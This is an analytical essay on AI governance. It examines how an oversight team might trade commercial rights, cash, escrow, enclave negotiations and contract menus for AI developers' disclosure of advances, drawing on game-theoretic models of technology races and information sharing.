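Young (2025), in *Who's Driving?*, proposes that AI developers make cryptographic commitments before every major training run, covering the model's architecture, its range of sizes and the planned computing power. They would later use zero-knowledge proofs, which show that a statement is true without revealing anything else, to demonstrate that they had kept to the plan. The proposal is a sketch and has not been tested.

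Stephenson and colleagues raise two objections to selling ideas with such proofs. The first is that a proof covers only what the buyer thought to ask. In their example, someone who wants a forklift sees proof that the item for sale can lift 10,000 pounds on very little petrol, and receives an elephant. An oversight team could similarly fail to ask about a dangerous property. The second objection is that merely learning that a project has succeeded can help rivals. During the Manhattan Project, news of a controlled chain reaction would have steered competing programmes away from dead ends.

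Staged disclosure gives the team more evidence. The laboratory might report a test result, then let the team run its own tests on the model, and explain the training method only once the two sides have agreed terms. The team's own tests are good evidence of what the model can do, but they don't show how easily someone else could reproduce it. If the talks break down at that point, the team has an alarming result without knowing how the laboratory achieved it.

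Disclosing an advance in stages can also help the developer raise a bond. In biotechnology, for instance, an inventor may be able to patent a host cell but not the accompanying process. In Anton and Yao's 2005 model, the inventor earns more by selling the protected part first than by selling both together, because the proceeds enlarge the bond for the unprotected part. An AI developer could likewise report a patentable chip design first, then use the payment as a bond when reporting an unpatentable training method.

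The team could examine the method itself by sending inspectors to the laboratory, where they would read the code and watch a small training run but take no copies. This protects files better than ideas, since an inspector can easily remember a simple trick. The laboratory may also withhold material from the inspectors. *On closed-door AI safety research*, a 2025 forum post, suggests audits in which third parties have full access to a laboratory's safety research under non-disclosure agreements. Full access would make it harder for the laboratory to hide things, but auditors would still remember what they read.

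Stephenson and colleagues propose replacing human inspectors with AI agents whose memory can be erased. The buyer and the inventor each send an agent into a trusted execution environment, or enclave, a protected part of a computer that outsiders shouldn't be able to read. The inventor's agent explains the idea, the buyer's agent assesses it, and they bargain. If they agree, the enclave releases the idea and the payment together. Otherwise, it deletes everything. In their model, an inventor who could earn 40 alone from an idea worth 100 would get 70, and the buyer would get 30.

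This suits an investor better than an oversight team. If the talks fail over an idea that would help someone build a weapon, the team learns nothing about it. The designers could make the enclave release a warning whether or not the talks succeed, but the inventor's agent would then have a reason to withhold information.

The hardware isn't perfectly secure either. Stephenson and colleagues would split the secret among several providers, so that a certain number must collude to steal it, and they calculate the most valuable secret this can protect. If three must collude, each has a 50% chance of being detected, and the penalty is $10 million, their final formula gives $210 million. An earlier line of the derivation counts a theft as detected only if all three trip an alarm, which would lower the limit to about $4 million. The higher figure is reasonable if one alarm exposes all three. Even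 then, the protection has a limit, and a foreign intelligence service might not care about the penalty.

The agents must also be willing to disclose information. In *Security awareness in LLM agents*, Bottazzi and Park (2026) had ten language models play the inventor's agent and scored how much each revealed on a scale from 0 to 1. The average was 0.30 with no enclave, 0.45 when the prompt claimed there was one, and 0.47 when a security check also confirmed it. When the check failed, the average fell to 0.09. A passed check made seven models reveal more and three reveal less, including GPT-4o, whose disclosure fell by about 71%.

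The experiment did not use a real enclave, and one of the ten models also did the scoring, so these figures are rough. They still suggest that the models recognize a warning much more reliably than a reassurance. In an earlier trial with the board game Diplomacy, models that could negotiate under the enclave's rules formed fewer and weaker alliances.

A team can avoid having to value the idea if it announces in advance what it will pay for measurable results. But the results show only what the test measures, and developers will tailor their work to the test. A reward for reaching a certain level of hacking skill would pay laboratories to build systems that are better at hacking. It is also hard to write terms for an advance that nobody foresaw. Anton and Yao note in their 2002 paper that it may be impossible to define such a disclosure beforehand, and that a precise description can itself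 give the idea away.

The remaining option is for a neutral valuer to see the idea and tell the team only how valuable and how dangerous it looks. Anton and Yao think an intermediary such as a venture capitalist would have less reason to steal an idea than a direct buyer would. They also describe a model by Biais and Perotti in which an inventor consults two experts. An expert who wanted to steal the idea would still need the other's opinion, and asking for it would reveal that the idea looked promising. In frontier AI, the difficulty would probably be finding the experts, because many people who can judge a new training method work for a laboratory that would want it.

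### Once the team knows the secret

After disclosure, the developer depends on the team to keep its word. The team may delay the product for more tests, grant one year of exclusivity where the developer expected two, or pass the secret to a defence ministry or a favoured firm. An official may sincerely regret the terms after learning how dangerous the method is. Stephenson and colleagues give the example of John Harrison, the English clockmaker who solved how to find longitude at sea. Once he had shown his chronometer, officials kept changing the conditions for the reward, and it took him forty years and the help of George III to get it.

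A developer that fears the team will break its promise needs a larger payment to disclose. For the developer in the earlier example, secrecy was worth $70 million and reporting $66 million, so a payment of $4 million was just enough. If the team provides neither the protection nor the payment, reporting is worth only $48 million. A one-in-five chance of this raises the necessary payment to $9.5 million, and an even chance raises it to $26 million. A larger payment also means the team saves more by breaking its promise, so a team that developers distrust cannot easily solve the problem with money.

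The usual safeguards cover different kinds of breach:

| Safeguard | Unfair delay | A narrower right | A leak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statutory entitlement | Yes, if the law sets a deadline | Yes, if the law defines the right | No |
| Escrowed payment | Only for the cash | Only for the cash | No |
| Liability for leaks | No | No | Yes, if the developer can prove the source |
| Conflict-of-interest rules | Remove one motive | Remove one motive | Remove one motive |
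| Reputation | If other developers find out | If other developers find out | If other developers find out |

A statute is the firmest of these because the decision is no longer the team's. If the law gives 18 months' exclusivity to anyone who files a qualifying report, and the courts enforce it, the team gains nothing by changing its mind. The team can still be strict about which reports qualify, and a later legislature can repeal the law.

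Property rights of intermediate strength may do little to help a developer show how valuable an advance is. *Contracting and the Disclosure of Ideas in the Innovation Process* (Martimort, Poudou and Sand-Zantman, 2011) models an innovator who needs another firm to develop an idea, but that firm might leave once it knows what the idea is worth. Under intermediate property rights, innovators with better and worse ideas end up with the same contract, which reveals little about whose idea is better.

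Escrow, in which a third party holds money until the parties meet an agreed condition, can secure a cash payment but not a promise of confidentiality. The team deposits the money before the developer explains anything and cannot withdraw it at will. But the two sides have to set the amount before the team has seen the idea, which brings back Arrow's paradox. The team could instead deposit a generous maximum and let a neutral valuer decide how much to release.

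The natural remedy for leaks is damages. Anton and Yao observe in *Attracting skeptical buyers* (2008) that confidentiality agreements let sellers sue for unauthorized use, but that sellers often waive this protection to win over doubtful buyers. A small developer desperate for a hearing might do the same, so the law could make the protection impossible to waive. Anton and Yao also note that courts may find an implied duty of confidence even without a contract.

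The developer still has to show where a rival got the method, and the rival can plausibly claim to have thought of it independently. If the developer can prove only one leak in five, damages have to be five times the loss to compensate the developer on average.

Conflict-of-interest rules are meant to prevent leaks. They might bar the team's staff from owning shares in AI companies, or from joining a rival for two years after reading a report. Strict rules make it harder to recruit people who understand the reports, because many of them will want to go back to industry. Rules for individuals also don't help if the institution itself has a conflict, as when a government both checks AI systems and wants them for its army.

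Reputation can hold the team to its promise without a court, as long as the team expects to need more reports. Suppose breaking a promise saves the team 20, while future reports are worth 5 a year and the team values each year at 90% of the one before. The reports it stands to lose are worth 45 in total, so it keeps its promise. If other developers would find out about only two broken promises in five, the expected loss falls to 18 and the team is better off breaking its promise. Confidentiality makes broken promises hard to notice, since outsiders don't know what the developer disclosed or what the team promised. Reputation is also weakest for the largest advances, because after an advance that might decide the race, the team has few later reports to lose.

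### A promise the team should not make

A promise never to block its product would reassure a developer most, but the team would then have to stand by while the developer released something the team had just found to be dangerous. The team can instead promise to decide by a certain date, to block only on published grounds and to allow an appeal to an independent panel. These promises limit arbitrary refusals, but a developer with a dangerous product still has reason to keep quiet.

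Compensation can lead some of these developers to report. Suppose reporting is worth 76 if the product goes ahead and secrecy is worth 70. If the team blocks the product, the developer earns nothing and has still spent 15 on the checks. Without compensation, the developer reports only if it thinks the chance of a block is below about 7%. Compensation of 50 raises that threshold to about 15%. A developer certain of a block would need compensation of 85 to report.

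At that price, the team becomes a guaranteed customer for products too dangerous to sell. Arrow describes the same problem with fire insurance. Insurers won't cover goods for more than they are worth, because the owner would have a reason to burn them. Even ordinary cover makes people less careful. One remedy is to leave part of the loss with the policyholder. The team could likewise pay for the research and the checks but not all of the lost profit. Developers that fully expect a refusal would then still stay silent, unless the law penalized silence heavily enough.

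## Does the bargain hold when developers are racing each other?

A developer in a race has an extra reason not to disclose a breakthrough, because a rival can win while the oversight team is still running its checks. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022), named after the International Atomic Energy Agency, gives the fullest model of a deal made under that pressure.

The trade in their model runs in the opposite direction. The leader gives the laggard knowledge, and the laggard gives up the race in return. In a rights-for-disclosure bargain, the oversight team receives knowledge in exchange for commercial rights. The model is still useful because it shows when two rivals will keep a deal that nobody can force on them. The paper remains a preliminary draft, and the Centre for the Governance of AI's publications list, *International institutions and agreements*, still gives the July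 2022 version.

### A pact that rests on the threat of a race

Two states build up stocks of AI knowledge, and one starts ahead. Each period goes as follows:

1. Each state decides whether to do research, which costs 1.
2. A state that does research may make a discovery. It may also cause an accident, which hurts both states equally.
3. Each discovery beyond the current frontier might turn out to be transformative AI, which ends the race. Neither state knows in advance which discovery it will be.
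4. The state that is ahead can share some, all or none of its extra knowledge.

A state that alone holds a piece of knowledge earns a steady income from it, which the two states split if both hold it. The winner of the race also receives a prize in every later period, while the loser bears a cost.

Under the pact, the laggard does no research. Whenever the leader makes a discovery, it gives the laggard one older piece of knowledge, so the gap between them stays the same. The leader keeps only the final discovery to itself. If the laggard does any research, or the leader fails to share, both go back to racing permanently, a punishment game theorists call a grim trigger.

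Both states can gain from the pact. The leader is sure to win, the laggard gets knowledge without paying for research, and only one of them is causing accidents.

Stafford and Trager work through a case with these values:

| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| δ | Value today of 1 received next period | 0.95 |
| ν | Chance that a period of research yields a discovery | 0.4 |
| θ | Chance that a discovery at the frontier is transformative AI | 0.1 |
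| λφ | Expected cost to each state, per period, of accidents from one state's research | 0.25 |
| α | Income per period from one piece of knowledge | 0.9 |
| τ | Winner's gain per period | 1 |
| κ | Loser's cost per period | 4 |

A leader working alone would make a discovery every 2.5 periods on average and reach transformative AI after about 25. Whether the pact holds depends on how many discoveries separate the two states:

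| Gap | Laggard | Leader | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Defects | Would cooperate | Race |
| 2 | Cooperates | Cooperates | Pact |
| 3 or more | Would cooperate | Defects | Race |

A laggard one discovery behind has too good a chance of winning to give it up. A distant laggard has almost no chance, so it compares only the income from knowledge. Each piece of knowledge it acquires brings in 0.45 a period, worth 8.55 in total. Its own research would earn about 3.4 a period on average, or 2.2 after the costs of research and accidents. The pact gives it about 3.1 a period without those costs.

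The leader, by contrast, breaks the pact when the laggard is too far behind to win. Keeping one discovery to itself is worth 8.55 to the leader as well, and the race that follows lowers its payoff by only about 6.4, through extra accidents and the laggard's own discoveries. When the laggard is close, the leader does better by sharing, because it also risks losing the race.

Stafford and Trager call this the Goldilocks effect, since the gap must be neither too small nor too large. It arises only when ordinary advances are valuable enough for a laggard to do research even with no hope of winning. With the other values unchanged, such a laggard would drop out even without a deal if a piece of knowledge earned less than about 0.33 a period. If it earned far more than 0.9, no gap would support the pact, because both sides would gain too much by defecting.

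### Why higher stakes can help

When Stafford and Trager reduce the loser's cost κ from 4 to 1, the pact fails at every gap. The difference between winning and losing drops from 5 a period to 2, or from 100 to 40 in total. The laggard has less to gain from racing and would now accept the pact however close it was to the leader. But the leader has less to fear from losing, so winning is no longer worth what it would give up by sharing.

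A large enough prize makes cooperation possible, even though a bigger prize makes the laggard less willing to cooperate. There is always some gap between the two developers at which the laggard would accept. Higher stakes extend the range of gaps at which the leader will pay, until that range overlaps with the laggard's.

The result depends on who compensates whom. In a rights-for-disclosure bargain, the leader receives commercial rights for disclosing a breakthrough and doesn't compensate its rival for holding back, so fear of losing the race gives it no reason to accept. A bigger prize mostly makes secrecy more valuable to the leader.

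### Why knowledge can work where cash does not

Suppose the leader paid the laggard in cash instead, and the laggard would abandon any race once it was ten discoveries behind. The gap would then grow with every discovery the leader made. Once the gap reached ten, the leader could stop paying, because the laggard would no longer be a threat.

At a gap of nine, the laggard knows that the payments will end with the next discovery, so it starts racing while it still has a chance. The leader expects that and stops paying at nine, which gives the laggard a reason to race at eight. The same reasoning applies all the way back to the start, so the two never make a deal. A single large payment is no better, since the laggard can take the money and race anyway.

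Compensating the laggard with knowledge avoids the problem because it keeps the gap between the developers constant. The laggard can always go back to racing, so the leader always has a reason to keep sharing.

Cash can still work if discoveries are rare, because even the last stage before the payments stop may last long enough to keep the laggard in the deal. Stafford and Trager find some cases where only cash works and others where only knowledge does. Knowledge has the advantage when ordinary discoveries come quickly but transformative AI is still far off.

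A commercial right can resemble either kind of payment. If the oversight team grants five years of exclusivity outright for one report, the developer can take it and hide its next advance, just as a laggard can take a lump sum and race. If the team instead renews the right each year for as long as the developer keeps reporting, the developer would lose the right by stopping.

The developer also needs a threat against the team, which is to stop reporting. The arrangement works only while both sides expect more advances. In Stafford and Trager's model they always expect ten more on average, because each discovery has the same one-in-ten chance of being the last. A developer that believes its next advance will decide the race has no future rewards to protect, so a renewable right would give it little reason to report the advance the team most wants to hear about.

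The upper limit on the gap does not apply when a government grants the rights. The limit exists because the leader gives up some of its own advantage and stops doing so once it no longer fears the laggard. A government has no such reason to stop when one developer pulls ahead, although that developer will still need the largest grant of rights.

The punishment does not carry over either. Resuming the race is a threat to a state that has stopped racing, but a developer under a rights-for-disclosure bargain never stopped. The team can threaten only to withdraw the right or impose a penalty, and it must discover the breach before it can do either.

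Stafford and Trager suggest that an international body could arrange transfers of knowledge between rivals. Under one simple rule, the leader would hand over all its research up to a certain date. An oversight team could similarly pass on old reports after a delay, but the developers who wrote them would have to agree in advance and would want a higher reward.

### When rivals can hide what they are doing

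In the cases so far, each state can see whether the other is keeping the pact. Stafford and Trager test two versions in which one state cannot.

In the first, the laggard can do research in secret while still receiving the leader's knowledge. It can't profit from its secret discoveries without giving itself away, and an accident would expose it. For some parameter values the laggard would cheat, and the leader, expecting this, never agrees to share. But the pact survives when transformative AI is far off, or when accidents are likely or very harmful, even though the leader can't check directly. In those cases the laggard's small chance of winning isn't worth the cost of the research.

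In the other version, the leader can hide its discoveries, so the laggard can't insist on one transfer per discovery. Instead, the leader hands over one piece of knowledge every K periods. This can fail through bad luck alone. If K is 5 and the chance of a discovery is 0.4 a period, the leader has about an 8% chance of finding nothing between two transfers. If this happens often enough, the leader loses its lead and has nothing left to hand over. The laggard can't tell bad luck from cheating, so the race resumes. Even so, rational states would sometimes sign such a pact.

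The oversight team could borrow the idea of a fixed schedule, because a missing quarterly report is easy to notice, while an undisclosed breakthrough often isn't. But if the rules punish an empty report as a breach, honest developers will pad their reports or hold back a finding for a quarter when they have little else to report. It would be better to accept empty reports and check some of them at random.

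Weak monitoring does more damage when both sides have agreed to slow down. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, model two firms that choose how fast to develop AI while safety research advances at a fixed speed. If the more advanced firm gets ahead of safety research, a disaster could end both firms' profits. Under the firms' pact, both advance at the speed of safety research and race if either is caught going faster.

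The pact's weak point is the delay, L, before a firm's internal progress becomes visible. With a maximum speed of 1, a firm that secretly races gains a lead of (1 − g)L before its rival can respond. If the risk of disaster is low, the pact fails however short the delay. If the risk is high enough, the pact holds however long the delay, because racing isn't worth the danger even against a rival that races. Between these extremes, the pact holds only if the delay is short enough.

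This calculation uses the growth, discount and safety rates from one of their examples and assumes a constant risk of disaster whenever AI is ahead of safety research. The pact then holds only if firms learn of a breach within 0.09 units of time at a risk of 0.6, 0.35 at 0.8 and 0.61 at 0.9. The units are arbitrary, but the less firms fear a disaster, the sooner they need to know that a rival has broken the pact.

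Fudenberg and Koh conclude that firms can gain by committing to reveal internal progress before deployment, for example to an evaluator inside the company. A rights-for-disclosure bargain could serve the same purpose. Early reports let the team confirm that nobody is secretly racing ahead, which makes it safer for other developers to hold back, but only if the team tells them something about what it learns.

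Checks that halt the leader's work also let the follower catch up. In the calibration used in *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), a study of pauses between leading AI powers, the follower is six months behind and initially gets 81% of its progress from knowledge that spreads from the leader. It needs twelve months to catch a leader that has stopped, because the closer it gets, the less it has left to copy. That gives an oversight team more time than the six-month lead suggests. But the follower gains fastest at the start of a halt, so even a short check reduces the lead by a good part of the check's length.

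### What should the team tell rivals?

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, compare races in which states know each other's capabilities with races in which they don't. Each of two states has a capability, x, drawn at random between 0 and μ. It chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1, and its performance in the race is k = x − s. State i then beats state j with probability

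e^(mkᵢ) / (e^(mkᵢ) + e^(mkⱼ)).

The decisiveness of the race, m, is how much a small lead in performance counts. The winner's technology works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster, which leaves both states with nothing. If it works, the winner gets 1 and the loser gets 1 − η, where η measures how much a state minds losing to this particular rival.

The same formula shows how much checks can set a developer back in a race. Suppose two equal laboratories each have a 50% chance of winning, and one gives up 0.1 of performance to have its advance checked.

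| Decisiveness, m | Its chance if only it is checked | Its chance if both are checked |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 45% | 50% |
| 10 | 27% | 50% |
| 50 | Under 1% | 50% |

If winning is worth $100 million, the reward would have to cover a loss of about $5 million in the first case and nearly $50 million in the last. If both laboratories go through equal checks, neither falls behind, so in a decisive race the team may get more from applying the same checks to everyone than from increasing the reward.

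Emery-Xu and colleagues find that when capabilities are made public, states that learn they are far apart compete less, while those that learn they are close cut safety to win. With μ = 1.44 and η = 0.9, public knowledge makes a disaster less likely than private knowledge does if m is below about 6, and more likely if m is above that.

The danger of a close race is clearest in the extreme case where any lead guarantees victory. The leader then sets its safety level at its lead divided by η, up to a maximum of 1. With η = 0.9, a lead of 0.09 means a safety level of 0.1 and a 90% chance of disaster. A lead of 0.45 means a safety level of 0.5 and a 50% chance, and a lead of 0.9 eliminates the danger.

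When capabilities are private, the danger comes from weak states. They suspect they are behind, take risks to make up for it, and sometimes win. A less decisive race gives them a better chance of winning, but they don't become much more careful, because they can't tell whether they are still in contention.

The case against publicity is weaker than it might seem from the switch at 6. If μ and η keep the same values, the paper's formulas give a disaster risk of about 49% in the extreme case, whether capabilities are public or private. Publicity therefore does the most harm in races that are quite decisive but still depend partly on luck.

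The paper illustrates both effects with historical examples. In the late 1950s, the US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, and Khrushchev's boasts supported this. The United States rushed to build its own. By 1961 it had 40 and had learned that the Soviet Union had only 4. In the space race, by contrast, the launch of Sputnik showed everyone that the contest was close, and the United States sped up its own satellite programme. Both examples fit the model, but they don't test it, because Emery-Xu and colleagues chose them as illustrations.

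The missile case suggests a use for an oversight team. A state's own claims about its progress are suspect because the state wants to discourage its rivals. A trusted team that had seen the Soviet programme could have corrected the American estimate without revealing how anything worked.

The team could reveal that it has made a breakthrough, how far ahead it is, or how the breakthrough works. Revealing the method would destroy much of what the team wants to protect. Rivals can learn which line of research to pursue even from the bare news of a breakthrough. Revealing how far ahead the team is gives away less technical knowledge, but this kind of information makes a close, decisive race more dangerous.

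A team should choose a disclosure rule in advance that doesn't depend on who is ahead. If it spoke only to calm rivals, by telling laggards when they are hopelessly behind, they would soon learn to read its silence as a sign that the race was close. It could instead, for example, publish broad ranges of capability while a field is young and uncertain, and stop at a stage announced beforehand.

AI may already be past that stage. An earlier draft of *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Emery, Park and Trager, 2022) argues that a lead matters more when progress comes from adding computing power to known methods than when researchers are still looking for the right algorithm. The training method in the running example gets more out of the same computing power, so it could well be decisive if developers are competing on scale. That would give the team a reason not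 to reveal how far ahead its owner is.

Hostility between the rivals also matters. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) find in *Safety Not Guaranteed* that a laggard that is only moderately hostile to the leader does not use a risky technology unless it catches up. When hostility is high, a wide gap can be more dangerous than a narrow one, according to Emery-Xu and colleagues' summary of an earlier version. A very hostile rival that learns it is far behind could then take more risks.

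### Would rivals agree in advance to share?

Scientists compete too, yet they generally believe in sharing. In a survey of nearly 2,000 geneticists by Louis and colleagues (2001), 91% agreed that researchers should share all their relevant data. This measures their approval of sharing rather than their behavior, but it still needs explaining. The philosophers of science Michael Strevens and Remco Heesen have offered different explanations.

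Strevens imagines research groups agreeing on a rule for sharing what they know before any of them makes the discovery they are all pursuing. If they share, each is more likely to succeed eventually. Sharing might also change who gets there first, but he shows that each group's chance of beating the others stays the same if sharing helps them all in the same way, for instance by speeding everyone up by the same factor. In that case, every group gains from a contract to share everything. Another contract might be better still, such as one that requires stronger groups to share more, but Strevens thinks complicated terms would be too hard to agree on and enforce.

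The groups still need a contract, because each would do even better if it kept its own results while the others shared theirs. Askell and colleagues describe the same collective action problem in responsible AI development.

The argument depends on sharing helping everyone equally. Suppose a leader has a 10% chance of success each month and a laggard has 5%, with a further 5% chance each month that an outsider makes the discovery and ends the contest. Treating these as continuous rates gives the following chances:

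| | Leader wins | Laggard wins | Outsider wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| No sharing | 50% | 25% | 25% |
| Sharing speeds both up by half | 55% | 27% | 18% |
| Sharing speeds the leader up by a tenth and doubles the laggard's rate | 42% | 38% | 19% |

If both speed up by half, both gain and should sign. In the last row, the leader's chance falls by nearly 8 percentage points, so it would refuse. The last row is probably closer to AI, where the leader knows things the laggard does not and has less to learn in return. It might help if developers signed before they knew who would lead, but people who run successful laboratories usually think they already know who will.

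A commercial right could make the deal worthwhile for the leader. If the discovery is worth $100 million, unequal sharing costs the leader $7.7 million and earns the laggard $13.5 million. Both would be better off if the laggard paid the leader a licence fee of about $10 million. The oversight team could also keep reports confidential, so that the leader's knowledge never reaches the laggard. That would give up the faster progress that sharing brings, but the team might not mind slower progress.

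Safety research comes closer to meeting Strevens's condition, since knowing how to prevent an accident often does little to help a rival win. Developers who care at all about safety could therefore agree to share this research while keeping their other work secret. The agreement would be harder to keep whenever a safety technique also improved a product, and the parties would need some way to enforce it.

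In Heesen's model, scientists work through a project in stages, and whoever publishes a stage first gets the credit for it. A scientist who keeps a result secret gets a head start on the next stage but might lose the credit for this one. Heesen shows that scientists will publish each result as they get it, without needing a contract, if the credit for each stage is proportional to its difficulty or if early stages earn relatively more.

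Suppose two equally fast researchers are working on a project with two equally hard stages, and one has just finished the first. Her rival will publish that stage as soon as he finishes it.

- If she publishes now, she gets the first stage's credit and has an even chance of winning the second.
- If she waits, she has an even chance of finishing the second stage before her rival finishes the first, in which case she gets all the credit. Otherwise she loses the first stage's credit and competes for the second on equal terms.

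If each stage is worth half the credit, she gets 75% of the total on average by publishing and 62.5% by waiting. If the first stage is worth only 10%, she gets 55% by publishing and 72.5% by waiting, so she waits.

AI development looks more like the second case. Most of the profit comes at the end, when a developer has a product to sell, and being first to transformative AI could be worth more than all the earlier stages combined. How academic scientists behave is therefore a poor guide to what AI developers will do on their own.

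In a race, a credible promise of confidentiality can replace a large part of the reward for disclosure. In the example, someone would have to pay the researcher 17.5% of the whole prize to make her publish, because publication lets her rival catch up. If she could report in confidence to an oversight team instead, she would keep her head start, so a much smaller payment would be enough to cover the cost of the checks and the risk of a leak.

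## Which actors does the bargain convert, and why does it fail against determined ones?

Most of the developers described so far want to profit from an advance or win a race, and differ mainly in how far ahead they are. But developers also differ in their aims and fears, and some would refuse an offer that any profit-seeker would accept.

| Developer | What it wants or fears | What the bargain changes |
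|---|---|---|
| Profit-seeker with a narrow lead | Wants income; fears that a rival will overtake it | A great deal, because protection from rivals is valuable to it |
| Profit-seeker with a wide lead | Wants income; fears leaks and delay more than rivals | Little, unless the payment is large or it needs a licence |
| Cautious developer | Fears causing harm and would report without a reward | Perhaps how soon it reports, but not whether |
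| Developer that distrusts the oversight team | Fears a leak or a broken promise | Little, until the team offers guarantees that a court would enforce |
| Seeker of power or an ideological goal | Wants something that no market sells | Almost nothing |
| Developer outside any legal market | Wants illegal income or secret use; fears arrest | Nothing, because it can't go to court to defend a right |

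A profit-seeker with a narrow lead is the easiest to convert. In the earlier example, it needed only $4 million on top of exclusivity, while the leader needed $20.8 million. A developer that distrusts the team also needs a larger payment, unless a law guarantees its reward.

An amnesty might bring in some developers from outside the legal market. Suppose a hacker's method would earn $1 million from criminals and $3 million as a legal security product. The hacker gains by coming forward as long as the state won't prosecute. The amnesty won't bring the hacker in if criminals would pay more than any lawful customer.

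A developer's motives can also change. A company may want only profit when it signs, then make a breakthrough that offers its directors political power. The team would probably still treat it as a profit-seeker.

### The most that a commercial right can buy

The narrow-lead developer had an advance worth $100 million and a 30% chance of losing its market if it stayed silent. Secrecy was worth 70 and reporting 66. Suppose that a success nobody sees coming is worth a further 400 to this developer, and that reporting forfeits all of it. The 400 might come from a way into other people's computer systems, which is useful only until they know about it. Secrecy is now worth

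0.7 × (100 + 400) = 350,

while reporting is still worth 66.

Better terms don't come close to closing this gap of 284. Even with complete exclusivity, free checks and no risk of a leak, reporting would be worth only 100. A commercial right can't offer more than that, and this developer is a determined actor because its gain from secrecy is far higher.

The offer fails at secret gains far below 400. With perfect terms, the narrow-lead developer accepts only if its secret gain is below about 43. The leader, which has a 6% chance of losing its market, accepts only if its secret gain is below about 6, so it would refuse even if its secret plans were fairly modest.

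A penalty could close the gap in principle. With a 20% chance of detection, the fine would have to be 284/0.2 = 1,420, nearly three times the most the developer could gain. Any part of the fine beyond what the company owns would add no deterrence.

Detection does more good if it also ends the project. The developer then loses its gains as well as paying the fine:

| Fine, $ million | Detection needed if the developer keeps its gains | Detection needed if it loses them |
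|---|---|---|
| 0 | No rate is enough | 81% |
| 100 | No rate is enough | 63% |
| 500 | 57% | 33% |
| 1,420 | 20% | 16% |

These figures assume that the team finds the project before it succeeds. A fine imposed afterwards may be impossible to collect from a developer that has gained the power it wanted.

### Can a bigger offer raise the ceiling?

The ceiling applies to commercial rights, but a government could also offer cash. A payment of 284 would be enough in this example, and a government that feared a disaster costing billions might consider that cheap.

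But the team can't see the extra 400, so any developer can claim to have it. Nuclear diplomacy offers a parallel. Volpe (2015) argues in *Proliferation Persuasion* that states with the technical capacity to produce nuclear weapons often wait for long periods without doing so because they use the technology to bargain for concessions. A laboratory could similarly bring a dangerous project close to success, then wait for a better offer.

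Holding out can also work in the end. *When Strategic Optimism and Nonproliferation Collide* (Levine, 2015) recounts that India refused to join the Non-Proliferation Treaty as a state without nuclear weapons, so US law and international supply guidelines ruled out civilian nuclear trade with it. India tested weapons in 1998. The United States imposed sanctions, but then opened the talks that led to a nuclear agreement between the two countries. There may have been good diplomatic reasons for this, but a developer watching a similar case would learn that it could refuse the first offer and still get another.

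Wider privileges are another way to raise the ceiling. Trager (2022) argues in *The Security Governance Challenge of Emerging Technologies* that "arms control does not happen when it limits the power of the powerful". For lethal autonomous weapons, Trager considers letting a small number of actors develop the technology, which would give them a reason to keep it from others. States that did not develop it would receive security guarantees.

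An oversight team could also offer a determined developer a leading role in a national project. This might work, but it would give the developer some of the power that the team was worried about. A security guarantee has fewer drawbacks when a state wants a dangerous capability because it expects an attack. The state has less use for the capability once it has a strong ally's promise of defense.

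Some actors have aims that no offer can satisfy. Power over rivals is valuable because the rivals don't have it, so the team can't give it to everyone who asks. A group that believes it alone should control a technology, or that wants to cause a disaster, may value money only as a means to that end, and would spend the payment on the project.

### Joining in order to cheat

A determined actor can accept the bargain and still hide a dangerous advance. If it also has an ordinary one, it can report that, collect the reward and carry on with the dangerous one in secret.

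Whether a cheat gains by signing depends on how the team treats members. Suppose the law sets a fine of 500 for hiding a dangerous advance, whether or not the developer has signed, and the chance of detection is 20%. The expected fine is 100. If the team takes a signature as proof of good faith and checks members less closely, the chance might fall to 10%, and signing would save the cheat 50 even before it collects any reward. If signing instead brings inspectors and the chance rises to 40%, signing costs the cheat an extra 100.

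The laggard in Stafford and Trager's model sometimes had too little to gain from secret research. A developer with 350 at stake has much more reason to cheat.

Selective disclosure can be subtler than hiding a whole project. A laboratory could accurately report what a model can do with little computing power and leave out what it can do with a hundred times as much. The team can test the claims it receives, but it needs another source to notice what is missing, such as records of computing use or an employee willing to talk.

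### Paying for reports that would have come anyway

Much of the reward may go to cautious developers, who needed no persuading. Suppose ten developers each have an advance to report. Three are cautious, four have narrow leads, two have wide leads and one is determined. The team offers everyone exclusivity and the same cash payment.

| Cash payment, $ million | Developers that report | Total paid | Paid to cautious developers |
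|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 7 | 28 | 12 |
| 20.8 | 9 | 187.2 | 62.4 |

A payment of 4 brings in four extra reports at a cost of 7 each. Raising the payment to 20.8 brings in two more, at a cost of about 80 each, because everyone else who reports also receives the higher payment. The determined developer does not report at either payment.

Paying cautious developers helps them compete with less careful rivals and may persuade them to report a few months sooner. But the team shouldn't count their reports among the scheme's results. To measure the effect of the payments, the team would have to compare the nine reports with the three it would have received without paying, and it can't observe that second number.

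One remedy is to grant commercial rights only for disclosure beyond what a developer used to do. This gives the least to developers with a record of openness, and others would have a reason to become more secretive before the scheme began.

### A menu of contracts

The team can save some of this money by offering two contracts and letting each developer choose. Economists call this screening, because the choice reveals something about the developer's type.

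The menu works because exclusivity is worth much more to one type than to the other. After allowing for leaks, it is worth 18 to a narrow-lead developer and only 3.6 to a leader. The team could therefore offer one contract with exclusivity and a little cash, and another with no exclusivity and a lot of cash:

| Value to the developer, $ million | Narrow lead | Wide lead |
|---|---|---|
| Secrecy | 70 | 94 |
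| Exclusivity plus 6.4 in cash | 72.4 | 79.6 |
| No exclusivity, 24.4 in cash | 72.4 | 94 |

If the team adds a small amount to break the ties, developers with narrow leads choose exclusivity and leaders choose cash. For the four narrow-lead developers and two leaders, the menu costs 74.4. Offering all six exclusivity plus 20.8 each would cost 124.8.

To get this saving, the team has to pay a narrow-lead developer 6.4 rather than the 4 it would have accepted, so that it doesn't take the contract meant for leaders. The leaders also get no exclusivity on their advances, which is probably good for customers.

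No menu of contracts can separate cautious developers from the rest in this way. A cautious developer and a profit-seeker who both have narrow leads value exclusivity and cash alike. They differ only in what they would do without an offer, so they choose the same contract from any menu.

A menu can work better against cheats if one option includes inspections. Suppose the team pays an extra 10 to developers that accept surprise visits, which cost an honest developer 3 in disruption. The visits raise the chance of exposing a hidden project by 30 percentage points, and exposure ends the project. A cheat with 350 at stake then has an expected loss of 105 from accepting, so only honest developers take the extra 10.

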